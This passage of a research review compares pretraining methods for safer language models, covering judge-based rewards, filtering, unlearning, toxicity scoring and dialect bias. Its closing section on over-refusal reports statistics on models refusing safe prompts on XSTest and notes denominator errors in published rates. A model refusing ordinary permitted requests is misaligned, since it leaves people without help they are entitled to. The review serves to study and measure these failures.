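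The judge also makes mistakes. Without a reference text, GPT-OSS-120B labelled 21 per cent of original corpus suffixes as definite hallucinations, while GPT-4o, given the same prompt, labelled 2 per cent. Training used a reference, which helps, but the two models still agreed on only about 73 per cent of the generated continuations.

The safety run was better protected because the fine-tuned Llama judge gave the rewards and a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the results. But both models used the same prompt, so neither score reflected whether the text made sense after its prefix.

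Tan and colleagues also argue that their gains are not a form of distillation, in which a small model copies a larger one, because the safety-trained model outscored the Llama-3.1 8B base model on safety and quality. That comparison doesn't rule out distillation, because the judges and rewriters were post-trained models, which can teach safer behaviour than a base model of the same size shows. Training on the rewriter's text without a judge raised safety from 76.9 to 86.5, about two-thirds of the full gain.

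### The cost of judging

The quality score requires a judgement on each pair of rollouts, and sixteen rollouts make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. Over 2,000 steps of 256 prefixes, that comes to 61 million comparisons. If the average prefix is 1,000 tokens long, the judge has to process about 77 billion tokens of input, although reusing computation for shared prefixes can reduce this greatly. The training documents contain at most about 1 billion tokens. The safety run needed more comparisons per prefix because the original suffix was a seventeenth candidate.

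Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than next-token prediction, but argue that it makes good use of growing computing power, especially if developers run out of new text. That may be right, but their next-token baselines don't receive the same amount of computation, so the results can't show that rewards are the best way to use it.

Their own tests suggest that much of the judging improves the general quality of the text but adds little to its factuality. Using eight rollouts, which need only 28 comparisons per prefix, gave a factuality score of 56.9, compared with 57.6 for sixteen. Comparing each of the eight rollouts only with the original suffix reduced the number of comparisons to eight and the factuality score to 55.7, while the quality win rate fell much further, from 83.1 to 64.2 per cent.

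### Equal compute in RLP

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a method developed at NVIDIA, did compare a reward-based objective with a next-token baseline given roughly equal computation. Their model writes a short chain of reasoning, called a thought, before predicting a token from the corpus. The reward is the resulting improvement in prediction:

reward = ln p(next token | earlier text, thought) − ln p̄(next token | earlier text)

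Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, which predicts the token without first generating a thought. If a thought raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

RLP therefore needs no judge, but it doesn't make text safer or more truthful. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) points out that the rewards in RLP and two similar methods ultimately come from predicting the corpus. When the next word in the corpus is an insult, RLP rewards a thought for making that insult more predictable. RLP's contribution to alignment research is its experimental design.

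For each document, RLP picks one token at random, samples 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each before it, and rewards them. This takes far more computation than next-token training on the same documents, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained two baselines from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, one given as many input tokens as RLP and one given roughly as much computation. The averages below cover mathematics and science benchmarks.

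| Method | Input tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 34.19 |
| Next-token prediction, equal tokens | 170 million | 35.01 |
| Next-token prediction, equal compute | 6 billion | 38.04 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.36 |

With compute matched, RLP's lead fell from 8.35 points to 5.32, so more than a third of the original lead came from its larger compute budget. An appendix gives the compute-matched lead as 7.76 points, but that figure mistakenly uses the score of a different baseline, which was trained on 1 billion tokens. The paper's main results also call a baseline "compute equivalent" although it matches RLP only on input tokens.

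The 6 billion figure counts every token processed while generating thoughts as if it were an ordinary training token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call this an upper bound because generating a token takes only about a third as much computation as training on one. But RLP also trains on the thoughts it generates, and that step alone takes about as much computation per token as ordinary training. Any thoughts shorter than the limit would reduce the total, though. The two compute budgets are probably similar, but it isn't clear which is larger.

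The equal-token baseline also had a disadvantage unrelated to computation, because its batches held 6 million tokens and it therefore made only about 28 updates, while RLP made 200. Both used the same peak learning rate, although the best rate for one objective may be too low for the other. The equal-compute baseline made about 1,000 updates, so it is the fairer comparison in this respect too.

*LoopRPT* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to models that run the same layers several times, holds more of the training setup constant by giving its controls the same starting checkpoint, data, number of steps and schedule. In the 1.4-billion-parameter control, continued next-token prediction changed most scores very little but raised accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, from 20.6 to 29.4 per cent. Comparing only with the starting checkpoint would have credited that gain to the new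 objective. The paper calls these controls compute-matched, but equal steps don't guarantee equal computation when only one objective requires generating text.

The most useful equal-compute baseline for Self-Improving Pretraining would use the compute for judging to rewrite more documents instead, then train on the rewrites with next-token prediction. Rewrites alone account for most of the method's safety gain, so adding many more might produce the rest.

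## Measuring the loss of general language ability

Experiments so far have measured general ability by held-out loss, distance from a larger model, benchmark questions and the variety of generated text. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. For example, in the 2023 code experiment, filtering had the largest KL penalty but did best of the alternatives at writing working programs. Some objectives also change a score without changing the ability it is meant to measure.

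### What an average loss hides

Held-out loss is an average over whatever text the test contains. If the test mixes wanted and unwanted text, the total is:

total loss = share of wanted text × loss on wanted text + share of unwanted text × loss on unwanted text

Suppose that 2 per cent of the test tokens are abusive and that standard pretraining gives a loss of 3.00 on both kinds of text. Here are two invented alternatives:

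| Model | Loss on wanted text | Loss on abusive text | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| A | 3.00 | 8.00 | 3.10 | 22.2 |
| B | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 22.2 |

Models A and B have the same total perplexity, but Model A predicts wanted text as well as before and is worse only at predicting abuse, as intended, while Model B is worse at everything. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

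Leaving abusive text out of the test solves this problem, but it can create another if the training filter also selects the test text. Glarou and Jaggi measured general loss on held-out documents that passed their medical filter, and their filtered models did slightly better than unfiltered ones, by 0.02 to 0.03. This is probably because the filter removed 20 per cent of the corpus, so for the same number of training tokens, the filtered models saw a quarter more text like that in the test. The filter was also deliberately broad, and only 45 per cent of the documents it caught were medical. The non-medical ones were missing from both the training text and the general test, so general loss can't show how much removing them harmed the models.

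A broad average can miss a near-total loss of ability in one subject. When Glarou and Jaggi trained a 113-million-parameter model with gradient ascent, its general loss was 0.01 lower than with standard pretraining, but its loss on biology abstracts was 25.6 higher. Ordinary training and the ascent steps shared the optimizer's running averages of past updates. Keeping separate averages reduced the increase on biology to 0.57, while general loss hardly changed. Researchers therefore need to report loss by subject, especially for the harmless subjects closest to the unwanted text.

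### KL, benchmarks and samples

KL from a reference model, which the 2023 experiment used, equals the model's loss on text the reference model wrote, minus a constant. It therefore has the same averaging problem. If the reference model sometimes writes insults, a model that avoids them gets a worse KL.

Neither KL(reference ‖ model) nor held-out loss is good at detecting occasional nonsense, so someone also has to read samples of the model's output. Suppose a model writes exactly like the reference 90 per cent of the time and produces gibberish otherwise. It assigns every text at least 90 per cent of the probability that the reference does, so the KL is at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats per text. For texts of 64 tokens, that is 0.0016 nats per token, which is too little to notice, although a user would see gibberish in one answer out of ten.

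Sample diversity, the variety of words and phrases in generated text, can detect some of these failures, such as endless repetition. But more variety isn't always better. A random list of words is very diverse, so a comparison has to measure coherence separately. A model that has stopped producing insults has lost some variety, but that loss is intended. The comparison also has to hold temperature constant, because changing it alters diversity without changing the model.

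In a zero-shot benchmark, a model answers questions without being given examples or further training. The score is a more direct measure than loss of abilities that users care about, but a low score may only mean that the model can't handle the format. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on new questions of the same kinds rose from 23 per cent, no better than guessing, to 66 per cent. Before that training, the test would have shown almost nothing about what the models had learned.

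Glarou and Jaggi avoided the format problem by measuring task loss, the model's average loss on the text of the correct answer given only the question. Task loss changes smoothly even in small models whose accuracy is close to chance. But it doesn't account for the probabilities of the wrong answers. If a model halves its probability for a one-token correct answer and for each wrong answer, its task loss rises by 0.69 although it would still choose the same option.

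Finetuned benchmarks, such as the GLUE tests of 2023, first train the model on examples of each task. This also deals with format, but it measures what a model can learn quickly rather than what it can do as released. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model matched an unfiltered model's loss on medical articles after only two or three updates on such articles. A deficit that disappears this quickly may still affect everyone who uses the model without finetuning it.

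### Running each model as its users would

Some objectives change the format that a model expects, which makes raw perplexity unfair even on entirely wanted text.

Conditional training can raise measured perplexity because the test text lacks the tags used in training. In the 2023 experiment, 99 per cent of training sentences began with a tag. On untagged text, a model that has learned this pattern still assigns 99 per cent of the probability at the start of each sentence to a tag, leaving 1 per cent for all ordinary words. This adds −ln 0.01, or 4.6, to the loss on each sentence. With 25 tokens per sentence, the average loss rises by 0.18 per token, which raises perplexity from 20.1 to 24.1. Blocking the tags and rescaling the other probabilities removes this penalty.

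Supplying the correct tags creates a smaller bias in the other direction, because each tag provides information about the sentence that follows. If half the sentences are "good", the tag can lower the loss by at most ln 2, or 0.69, per sentence, which is 0.03 per token. Some differences between methods later in this section are no larger. Including the model's loss on the tags cancels the advantage.

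Loss masking and token removal do not train a model to predict flagged words, so its loss on them can be very high. The general test should keep these words in the context, because users will type them, but exclude their loss from the average. For a model trained with token removal, replacing flagged words with placeholders in the test text would make the task easier than real use, unless the finished product also hides those words.

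Training on rewards can sharpen a model's probabilities, making likely words even more likely. In the "You are a" example, the corpus frequencies of 60, 30 and 10 per cent give an expected loss of 0.90. If training sharpens them as a temperature of 0.5 would, they become 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and the loss on ordinary text rises to 1.02. The model has lost no information, since a temperature of 2 would restore the original probabilities exactly. An evaluator can check whether sharpening explains a higher loss by fitting one temperature per model on development text and measuring the loss again.

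| Training method | How to measure general loss |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | "Good" tag wherever the product would insert it, tags blocked elsewhere, loss on wanted text only |
| Token loss masking or removal | Flagged words visible in the context but not counted |
| Reward-based training | Raw probabilities, then again with a fitted temperature |

The same rule applies to benchmarks that require generated text. If a product will use a safety decoder that rejects some continuations, the decoder should be on during the test, because it may also reject correct answers.

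### How closely loss tracks capability

Two publications from November 2026 bear on whether general loss is worth measuring. Pachocki argued that tracking how well models predict text is key to understanding progress in AI, and released OpenAI's measurements for 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

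A general-loss increase of 0.02 may matter more than it seems, since OpenAI's base models took about a year to improve by that much before 2026. The comparison is rough because loss tends to be lower on code than on web text, so a change of 0.02 is a larger share of the loss on code.

Ivanov's data on 19 reasoning models with public weights also support the link. A linear formula using only base-model perplexity and release date explained 90 per cent of the variation in a general capability index. The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on web text, code or a mixture of other sources.

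However, Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that although loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models whose pretraining losses are roughly equal but whose capability scores are 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

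Differences in tokenizers also complicate comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token.

The link between loss and capability is less certain for the objectives compared here. Developers of ordinary models generally try to reduce loss on all their text, so losses on different subjects tend to fall together. Gradient ascent and filtering deliberately break that pattern, as in the run where general loss stayed intact but biology was ruined. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make a related objection to using perplexity to limit AI development, that developers could game it. General loss is a good first check on an unusual objective, but benchmarks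 and losses on neighbouring subjects are also needed.

### Token and document filtering at equal loss

Once researchers have measured each method's results at a range of strengths, they can compare methods that lose the same amount of general language ability to see which removes more unwanted behaviour. They can also compare methods that remove the same amount of unwanted behaviour to see which preserves more general ability.

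Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering as ways to remove medical knowledge. They trained 521-million-parameter models on educational web pages after filtering out between 3 and 50 per cent of the tokens. They measured loss on medical articles, where higher was better, and on biology papers, where lower was better. At any given medical loss, token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering.

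Medical words are scattered through ordinary documents. Only about 23 per cent of documents had no medical tokens, and in the documents that the document classifier flagged, only about half the tokens were medical. Dropping those documents therefore discards about as much non-medical text as medical text.

The test was probably somewhat biased towards token filtering. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their test texts with the same procedure they had used to label the token classifier's training data, whereas the document classifier learned from labels supplied by a language model. But results on multiple-choice questions, which don't depend on those labels, also supported token filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered models were weaker than the document-filtered one on two medical tests and equal to it on the non-medical ones. However, token filtering slightly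 reduced performance on biology compared with no filtering.

#### Effective compute

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford also converted them into computing power. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and fitted a curve of loss against compute. From that curve, they read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to be as bad at medicine as the filtered one:

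slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. In these experiments the amount of training text grew with model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. With document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With token removal, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million.

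The larger figure, 7,000, is less certain. The paper gives 61 million parameters as the smallest size in its pretraining experiments, and a model of that size uses only about 890 times less compute than the largest. The list of training settings also includes a 13-million-parameter model, but if that model wasn't part of the baseline curve, the 7,000 figure depends on extending the curve beyond the trained models. Even then, token removal would be far ahead of document filtering.

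Effective compute also makes small declines in general ability easier to judge. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen only for illustration. A general loss of 3.03 instead of 3.00 is then equivalent to training with about 18 per cent less compute. Papers that report the slowdown on unwanted text should also report it on wanted text.

Rathi and Radford warn that loss makes loss masking look more effective than it is. The same bias affects the slowdown, and it applies to token removal as well as masking. They avoid this bias by asking open-ended health questions and having a language model judge the answers. Their main text reports that answers from token-filtered models were 10 times less likely to be correct and 4 times less likely to be relevant or coherent, while the figure caption gives up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for the others.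 Both sets of figures show a clear loss of medical ability. The models' answers to ordinary requests were only slightly worse.

Even a few wrong labels made token filtering much less effective. In larger models, a stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier but reduced general performance. Starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

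### DETER from 113 million to 1 billion parameters

Glarou and Jaggi used the same kind of data to test DETER, their combination of document filtering and occasional gradient-ascent steps on medical documents. They compared it with document filtering alone, token removal, and RMU, which pushes a finished model's internal representations of medical text towards a random direction.

They mainly measured how hard it is to undo the removal. They finetuned each model on medical articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on new PubMed articles. The table shows losses before finetuning, as differences from standard pretraining on the full corpus. The last column divides each method's finetuning token count by the count for document filtering at the same size.

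| Parameters | Method | General loss | General task loss | Biology task loss | Medical task loss | Finetuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | Document filtering | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 | 1.0× |
| 113M | Token filtering | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.80 | +2.39 | 1.3× |
| 113M | RMU | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.96 | +3.54 | 1.3× |
| 113M | DETER | +0.02 | +0.10 | +1.01 | +3.94 | 3.1× |
| 224M | Document filtering | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 | 1.0× |
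| 224M | Token filtering | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.61 | +2.47 | 1.5× |
| 224M | RMU | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.78 | +3.61 | 1.4× |
| 224M | DETER | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.73 | +4.19 | 4.1× |
| 521M | Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 1.0× |
| 521M | Token filtering | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.72 | +2.61 | 1.5× |
| 521M | RMU | +0.04 | +0.14 | +1.01 | +5.10 | 1.4× |
| 521M | DETER | +0.04 | +0.17 | +0.70 | +4.79 | 13.5× |
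| 1,030M | Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 1.0× |
| 1,030M | Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 2.2× |
| 1,030M | RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 1.5× |
| 1,030M | DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 20.4× |

At similar general loss, DETER was much harder to undo than the other methods, and its lead grew with model size. The matching was only approximate, however:

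- Document filtering alone had a general loss 0.03 to 0.06 below DETER's, so the ratios in the last column don't compare methods at equal general loss.
- Glarou and Jaggi chose a token-filtering rate of 15 per cent to match DETER at 113 million parameters and kept it for the next two sizes. At 1,030 million they raised it to 20 per cent and made DETER's ascent steps weaker. Token filtering then had the higher general loss, by 0.05.
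- They let RMU lose more general ability than DETER and picked its most resistant setting within that allowance.
- DETER used about 2 per cent more compute than the filtered baseline, plus extra memory.

The mismatches with token filtering at the largest size and with RMU mostly favour DETER's competitors on resistance, so they can't explain its lead. But because the settings change at the largest size, the rise from 13.5 to 20.4 isn't purely an effect of scale.

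The choice of general measure also changes which method appears to lose less general ability. At 1,030 million parameters, DETER had a much smaller increase in general loss than token filtering, but a slightly larger increase in general task loss. The difference in task loss may be noise. The task losses in the table are averages over four late checkpoints, and using only the final checkpoint changes DETER's figure at 521 million parameters from +0.17 to +0.28. Each model also had only one pretraining run, and the repeats changed only the order of the finetuning data.

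The ratio of 20 describes how fast a model relearns to predict medical articles, which may differ from how fast it recovers medical ability. When the 521-million-parameter filtered model reached the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, its medical task loss had risen from +1.37 to +1.54. A few updates had probably taught it how PubMed articles are written, without much medicine. DETER's task loss fell from +5.33 to +2.32 during its much longer finetuning, but it too was still well above the unfiltered model's. DETER's resistance was also very brief in absolute terms, lasting 2.09 million tokens at the largest size, or about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text.

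### From medicine to toxicity, code and factuality

The design of these experiments would work for any kind of unwanted text. Researchers can vary each method's strength, compare methods at equal general loss, and add a test on harmless text that resembles what they removed. For toxicity, the harmless text could be news reports about hate crimes, novels with abusive characters, or writing in dialects that classifiers wrongly flag. For code, it could be secure programs that use the same functions as insecure ones.

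The results of the medical experiments may not carry over to other domains, such as toxicity. Those experiments tried to make a model ignorant of medicine, but a model that can't recognise abuse is a poor moderator and may not notice when a user is being abusive. A high loss on toxic text is therefore not enough to show that the training succeeded.

Rathi and Radford give another reason for caution. After training to refuse health questions, their token-removal model refused about twice as many of them as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. They suggest that the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That shortcut wouldn't work for toxicity, because toxic text mostly consists of familiar words. Rathi and Radford still expect filtering to help with a model's character and other alignment problems, but they didn't test this.

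Insecure code is harder to filter by token because the flaw is often something missing, such as a check on the length of an input, so there is no token to remove. Gradient ascent on whole insecure files would also penalise the many correct lines around the flaw.

Factual errors don't form a separate subject, so a classifier that sorts text by topic can't find them. Lowering the probability of a wrong birth year also spreads that probability over all the other years, without indicating which one is right. A high loss on false statements isn't enough to measure the effect, because the model may be bad at the whole topic. Comparing its loss on true and false versions of the same sentence would show whether the high loss is specific to false statements.

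## Measuring toxicity

Toxicity tests score samples of a model's writing, because users see only what it writes, while its loss on abusive text measures how well it predicts abuse. For almost a decade the usual scorer has been the Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.9 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.6, but not necessarily nastier.

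### Prompts and summary measures

The best-known prompt set comes from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from English web text, with 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt. About 22,000 prompts are toxic, meaning that they score above 0.5, and 77,000 are not. The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Three summaries are common:

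- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 is toxic.
- Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that are toxic.

The choice of summary has a large effect. If every continuation has a 1 per cent chance of being toxic, the toxic fraction is 1 per cent but the toxicity probability is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22 per cent. Halving the chance to 0.5 per cent lowers the toxicity probability to 12 per cent. Halving the chance from 20 to 10 per cent lowers it only from 99.6 to 93 per cent, so this measure can change little even when a very toxic model improves a lot.

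Toxicity probability also depends on how the toxic text is spread across prompts. Suppose a second model writes toxic text a quarter of the time after 4 per cent of prompts and never after the others. Its toxic fraction is also 1 per cent, but its toxicity probability is only 4 per cent.

The number of samples per prompt also has to be equal. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, a slow method that steers a model's internal representations away from toxicity as it generates text. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM had a toxicity probability of 17 per cent, against 23 per cent for a model with further pretraining on non-toxic text. If PPLM's figure was computed from 10 samples, its figure for 25 samples would be between 17 and 37 per cent, and the ranking could reverse.

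ToxiGen, another common dataset, contains benign and toxic machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups. It focuses on implicit hate, which may not include slurs. Researchers use it as a source of prompts and to test whether a model can recognise toxicity.

### How test settings reorder methods

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned web corpus. For some models, they first removed documents with Perspective scores above a threshold. The table gives toxicity probabilities for models trained with two of these filters and for the standard model with PPLM applied.

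| Method | No prompt, 20 tokens | Toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, up to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 87% | 44% | 37% |
| Filter at 0.2 | 9% | 63% | 28% | 13% |
| Filter at 0.1 | 11% | 56% | 20% | 6% |
| PPLM | 5% | 76% | 25% | 22% |

Of the three treatments, PPLM performs best without a prompt and worst with toxic prompts. On non-toxic prompts, it does better than the milder filter at 20 tokens but worse at 100.

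Length may not fully explain that last reversal, because the longer test also removed unfinished sentences. Stopping after exactly 20 tokens can cut a harmless word so that the remaining letters spell a swear word. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it missed any abuse later in long samples.

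Both prompt studies used a fixed top-p of 0.9 and did not compare temperatures, but temperature can also change how models rank. Suppose that at temperature 1, model A has a 2 per cent chance of writing an insult after every prompt. Model B has a 60 per cent chance after one prompt in a hundred and no chance after the rest, for an average of 0.6 per cent. If each choice is between one insulting and one harmless token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts A's rate to 0.04 per cent and raises B's to 0.69 per cent. Because the safer model changes with temperature, a comparison needs at least two temperatures.

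### Human ratings of detoxified models

Welbl and colleagues also had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. They included extra texts with high Perspective scores, then weighted the results to correct for this. Average human ratings fell along with the Perspective scores, which confirms that the treatments reduced toxicity.

However, the highest scores became much less reliable. After the strongest treatments, human raters judged most of the texts that scored above 0.75 harmless. Many of the texts wrongly flagged as toxic mentioned minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 per cent of the standard model's texts that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2 per cent of those from the most strictly filtered model.

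When few of a model's texts are toxic, a classifier's false alarms can hide real progress, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 5 per cent of a model's texts are toxic, 81 per cent of the flagged texts really are toxic. If only 0.2 per cent are toxic, that figure drops to 14 per cent. The share of all texts that get flagged falls from 4.95 to 1.16 per cent, about a fourfold drop, although true toxicity has fallen 25-fold. Measured differences between two good methods may therefore mostly reflect how often each triggers false alarms.

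A safety classifier can agree closely with human raters and still miscount unsafe responses. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), a classifier agreed with people on 96 per cent of a detoxified model's English responses, but it labelled 7 responses unsafe where the people labelled 3. Researchers should have people check the flagged texts from each method, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones.

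The strictest filter kept only 22 per cent of C4's documents and raised the model's loss to about that of a standard model less than a third of its size. Loss rose by 0.9 on the most toxic documents, as intended, but also by 0.17 on the least toxic.

### The cost to minority dialects

Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 27.9 per cent of a sample of tweets in African American English, compared with 15.4 per cent of tweets in white-aligned English, the variety more associated with white Americans. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering C4 with Perspective's scores increased a model's loss more on tweets in African American English than on those in white-aligned English.

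The same bias distorts the test results. When the researchers used the tweets as prompts, the strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 22 per cent after prompts in African American English and 14 per cent after prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found no such gap, with average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 (standard errors 0.03 and 0.04), though they rated only 100 texts for each model and dialect.

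*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) measured the side effects of four methods for detoxifying a trained model, using harmless tweets in white-aligned English and their equivalents in African American English. Even before detoxification, GPT-2 medium's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. Strengthening one method, GeDi, raised that ratio to almost 400, which widened the gap in loss per token from about 1.1 to 6.0.

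Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations with the original model's, using 50 prompts in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English. All the detoxification methods were worse at staying on topic after the African American English prompts. The researchers attribute this to the training labels, because annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse.

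These effects may differ in size for pretraining objectives, but a biased scorer affects those too. Comparing losses on matched tweets is a way to check without collecting new samples or ratings.

### Scores that changed, and the end of Perspective

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49 per cent drop, but these counts give 46 per cent.

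They also rescored the saved outputs of 37 models from HELM, a public benchmark. The toxic fractions of 13 models changed, which moved 24 models in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090, even though its text hadn't changed. A newer method could therefore look better than an older one only because it was scored later.

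Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. The archive can't be used to score new text, and because it is a single snapshot, it can't be used to recreate the scores of earlier versions of Perspective.

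Perspective has no direct replacement. Detoxify, the scorer in the 2023 experiment, has public weights that researchers can keep fixed, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service may change without being renamed, as Perspective did. Open-weight guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe text, take a written definition of what to flag, so their results depend on that prompt as well as the model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them.

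The safest way to compare toxicity across years is to save every generated text and score old and new texts with the same version of an open classifier. If the old texts are lost, the published scores are not a sound basis for ranking a new method against an old one.

### Newer classifiers and language-model judges

Language-model judges now match human ratings more closely than older classifiers do, at least on short English sentences. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 15 people rate each of 521 machine-written sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7. They tested ten models as judges, each with three prompts and four rating scales. The judges' average scores were off by 0.16 points in either direction, while those of the older classifiers Detoxify and Perspective were too low by 1.03 and 0.82 points.

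That comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers because it treats a probability of toxicity as a degree of toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) points out that neither Perspective nor Detoxify measures severity. Comparing how well each scorer ranks the sentences would be fairer. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) found that a toxicity classifier correlated better with human ratings than all the language-model judges in only one of nine languages, Chinese.

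Toxicity scores depend on the judge model, its prompt and the rating scale. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because zero suggests "neutral". Detailed prompts with examples reduced the average error from 0.21 to 0.12. The choice of judge model mattered more than either the prompt or the scale. A paper therefore needs to report all three and keep them the same for every method it compares.

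Newer systems still have trouble with words that are abusive only in some contexts. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, including two current guard models, on hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages. Many of these sentences share the same words, such as a slur that one speaker uses as an attack and another uses with pride. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a typical native speaker at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety software, but the tests and systems are public.

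Dialect bias also persists. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested the reward models used in post-training and found them 4 per cent less accurate on African American Language. Language-model judges of toxicity may have a similar bias, but reward models score general preference, so testing the judges directly on matched dialect pairs would be more informative.

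### Coherence and over-refusal

Meaningless text can get a nearly perfect safety score, as in the Self-Improving Pretraining experiment, so toxicity results need a measure of coherence on the same samples. For a base model, that measure should include whether a continuation stays on topic.

After instruction tuning, a model can avoid toxicity by refusing to answer. XSTest checks whether it refuses too much. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and many of the safe prompts contain alarming words. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that the model refuses. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains that the unsafe prompts therefore don't belong in the denominator.

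This detail may have affected published figures. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22 per cent of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44 per cent. Neither percentage gives a whole number of prompts out of 250, but they match 19 and 2 out of all 450 prompts. If 450 was the denominator, the correct rates are 7.6 and 0.8 per cent.

The same audit found that several models refused far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, so one benchmark isn't enough. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses XSB, a newer test with 340 safe prompts, to count partial refusals separately from full ones. Otherwise, a model that answers half of a harmless question might be counted as fully helpful.

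### Can toxic pretraining data help?

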